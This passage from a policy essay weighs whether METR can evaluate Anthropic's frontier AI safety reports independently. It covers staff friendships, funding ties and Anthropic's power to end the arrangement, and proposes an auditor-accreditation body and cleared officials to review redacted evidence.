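- **Friendships.** METR has itself disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be in an audit.
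- **Numbers.** METR had about 35 employees, few of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.
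- **Power.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

METR does not appear to have answered these charges one by one, but it has disclosed much about its work. In May, METR (2026) published both the original and the updated version of its review of Anthropic's February report, and explained how they differed and how it had carried out the review. It has told readers when a company could redact or veto its work. In August, it also announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so a single grant of $10 million probably matters less than Gyges suggests, though that depends on who gave the rest.

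Ajeya Cotra gives the best general reply, though she does not mention Gyges. She works at METR but was giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Outsiders would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement on hard questions. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks a careful reader of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack can interpret it about as well as she can.

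This is a good answer for reports like that one, but it is much weaker for the November assessment. Outsiders can't read most of the evidence that persuaded METR, so they have to trust its judgement, and friendship matters most when they do.

METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold without saying so. A captive evaluator would be unlikely to say either. Yet in each of these reviews METR also agreed that the risk was low, which was the conclusion Anthropic cared about most. METR may have been right, but we can't tell from the reviews whether it was lenient, because an honest evaluator and a slightly lenient one could both have written them. Any leniency might appear in which questions the evaluators chose not to pursue rather than in the published verdict.

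Gyges considers the friendships the most serious problem and the lack of legal power the least. The comparison with the FDA suggests the opposite order. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, and its staff often go on to work for them, but no company can send the reviewers home or withhold the patient data. Even if METR's staff knew nobody at Anthropic, they would still need its permission to stay. Friendships matter too, since the FDA had all its legal powers when its officials worked so closely with Biogen. But a government can do more about the lack of legal power than about the friendships, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked with the people who build them.

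*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers create a body to oversee auditors, with authority to withdraw their accreditation. Such a body could assign an evaluator to each company, so that companies no longer chose their own. A law could also let evaluators show redacted evidence to a few officials with security clearance. Those officials could then tell the minister whether the pages METR could not publish supported its conclusion.
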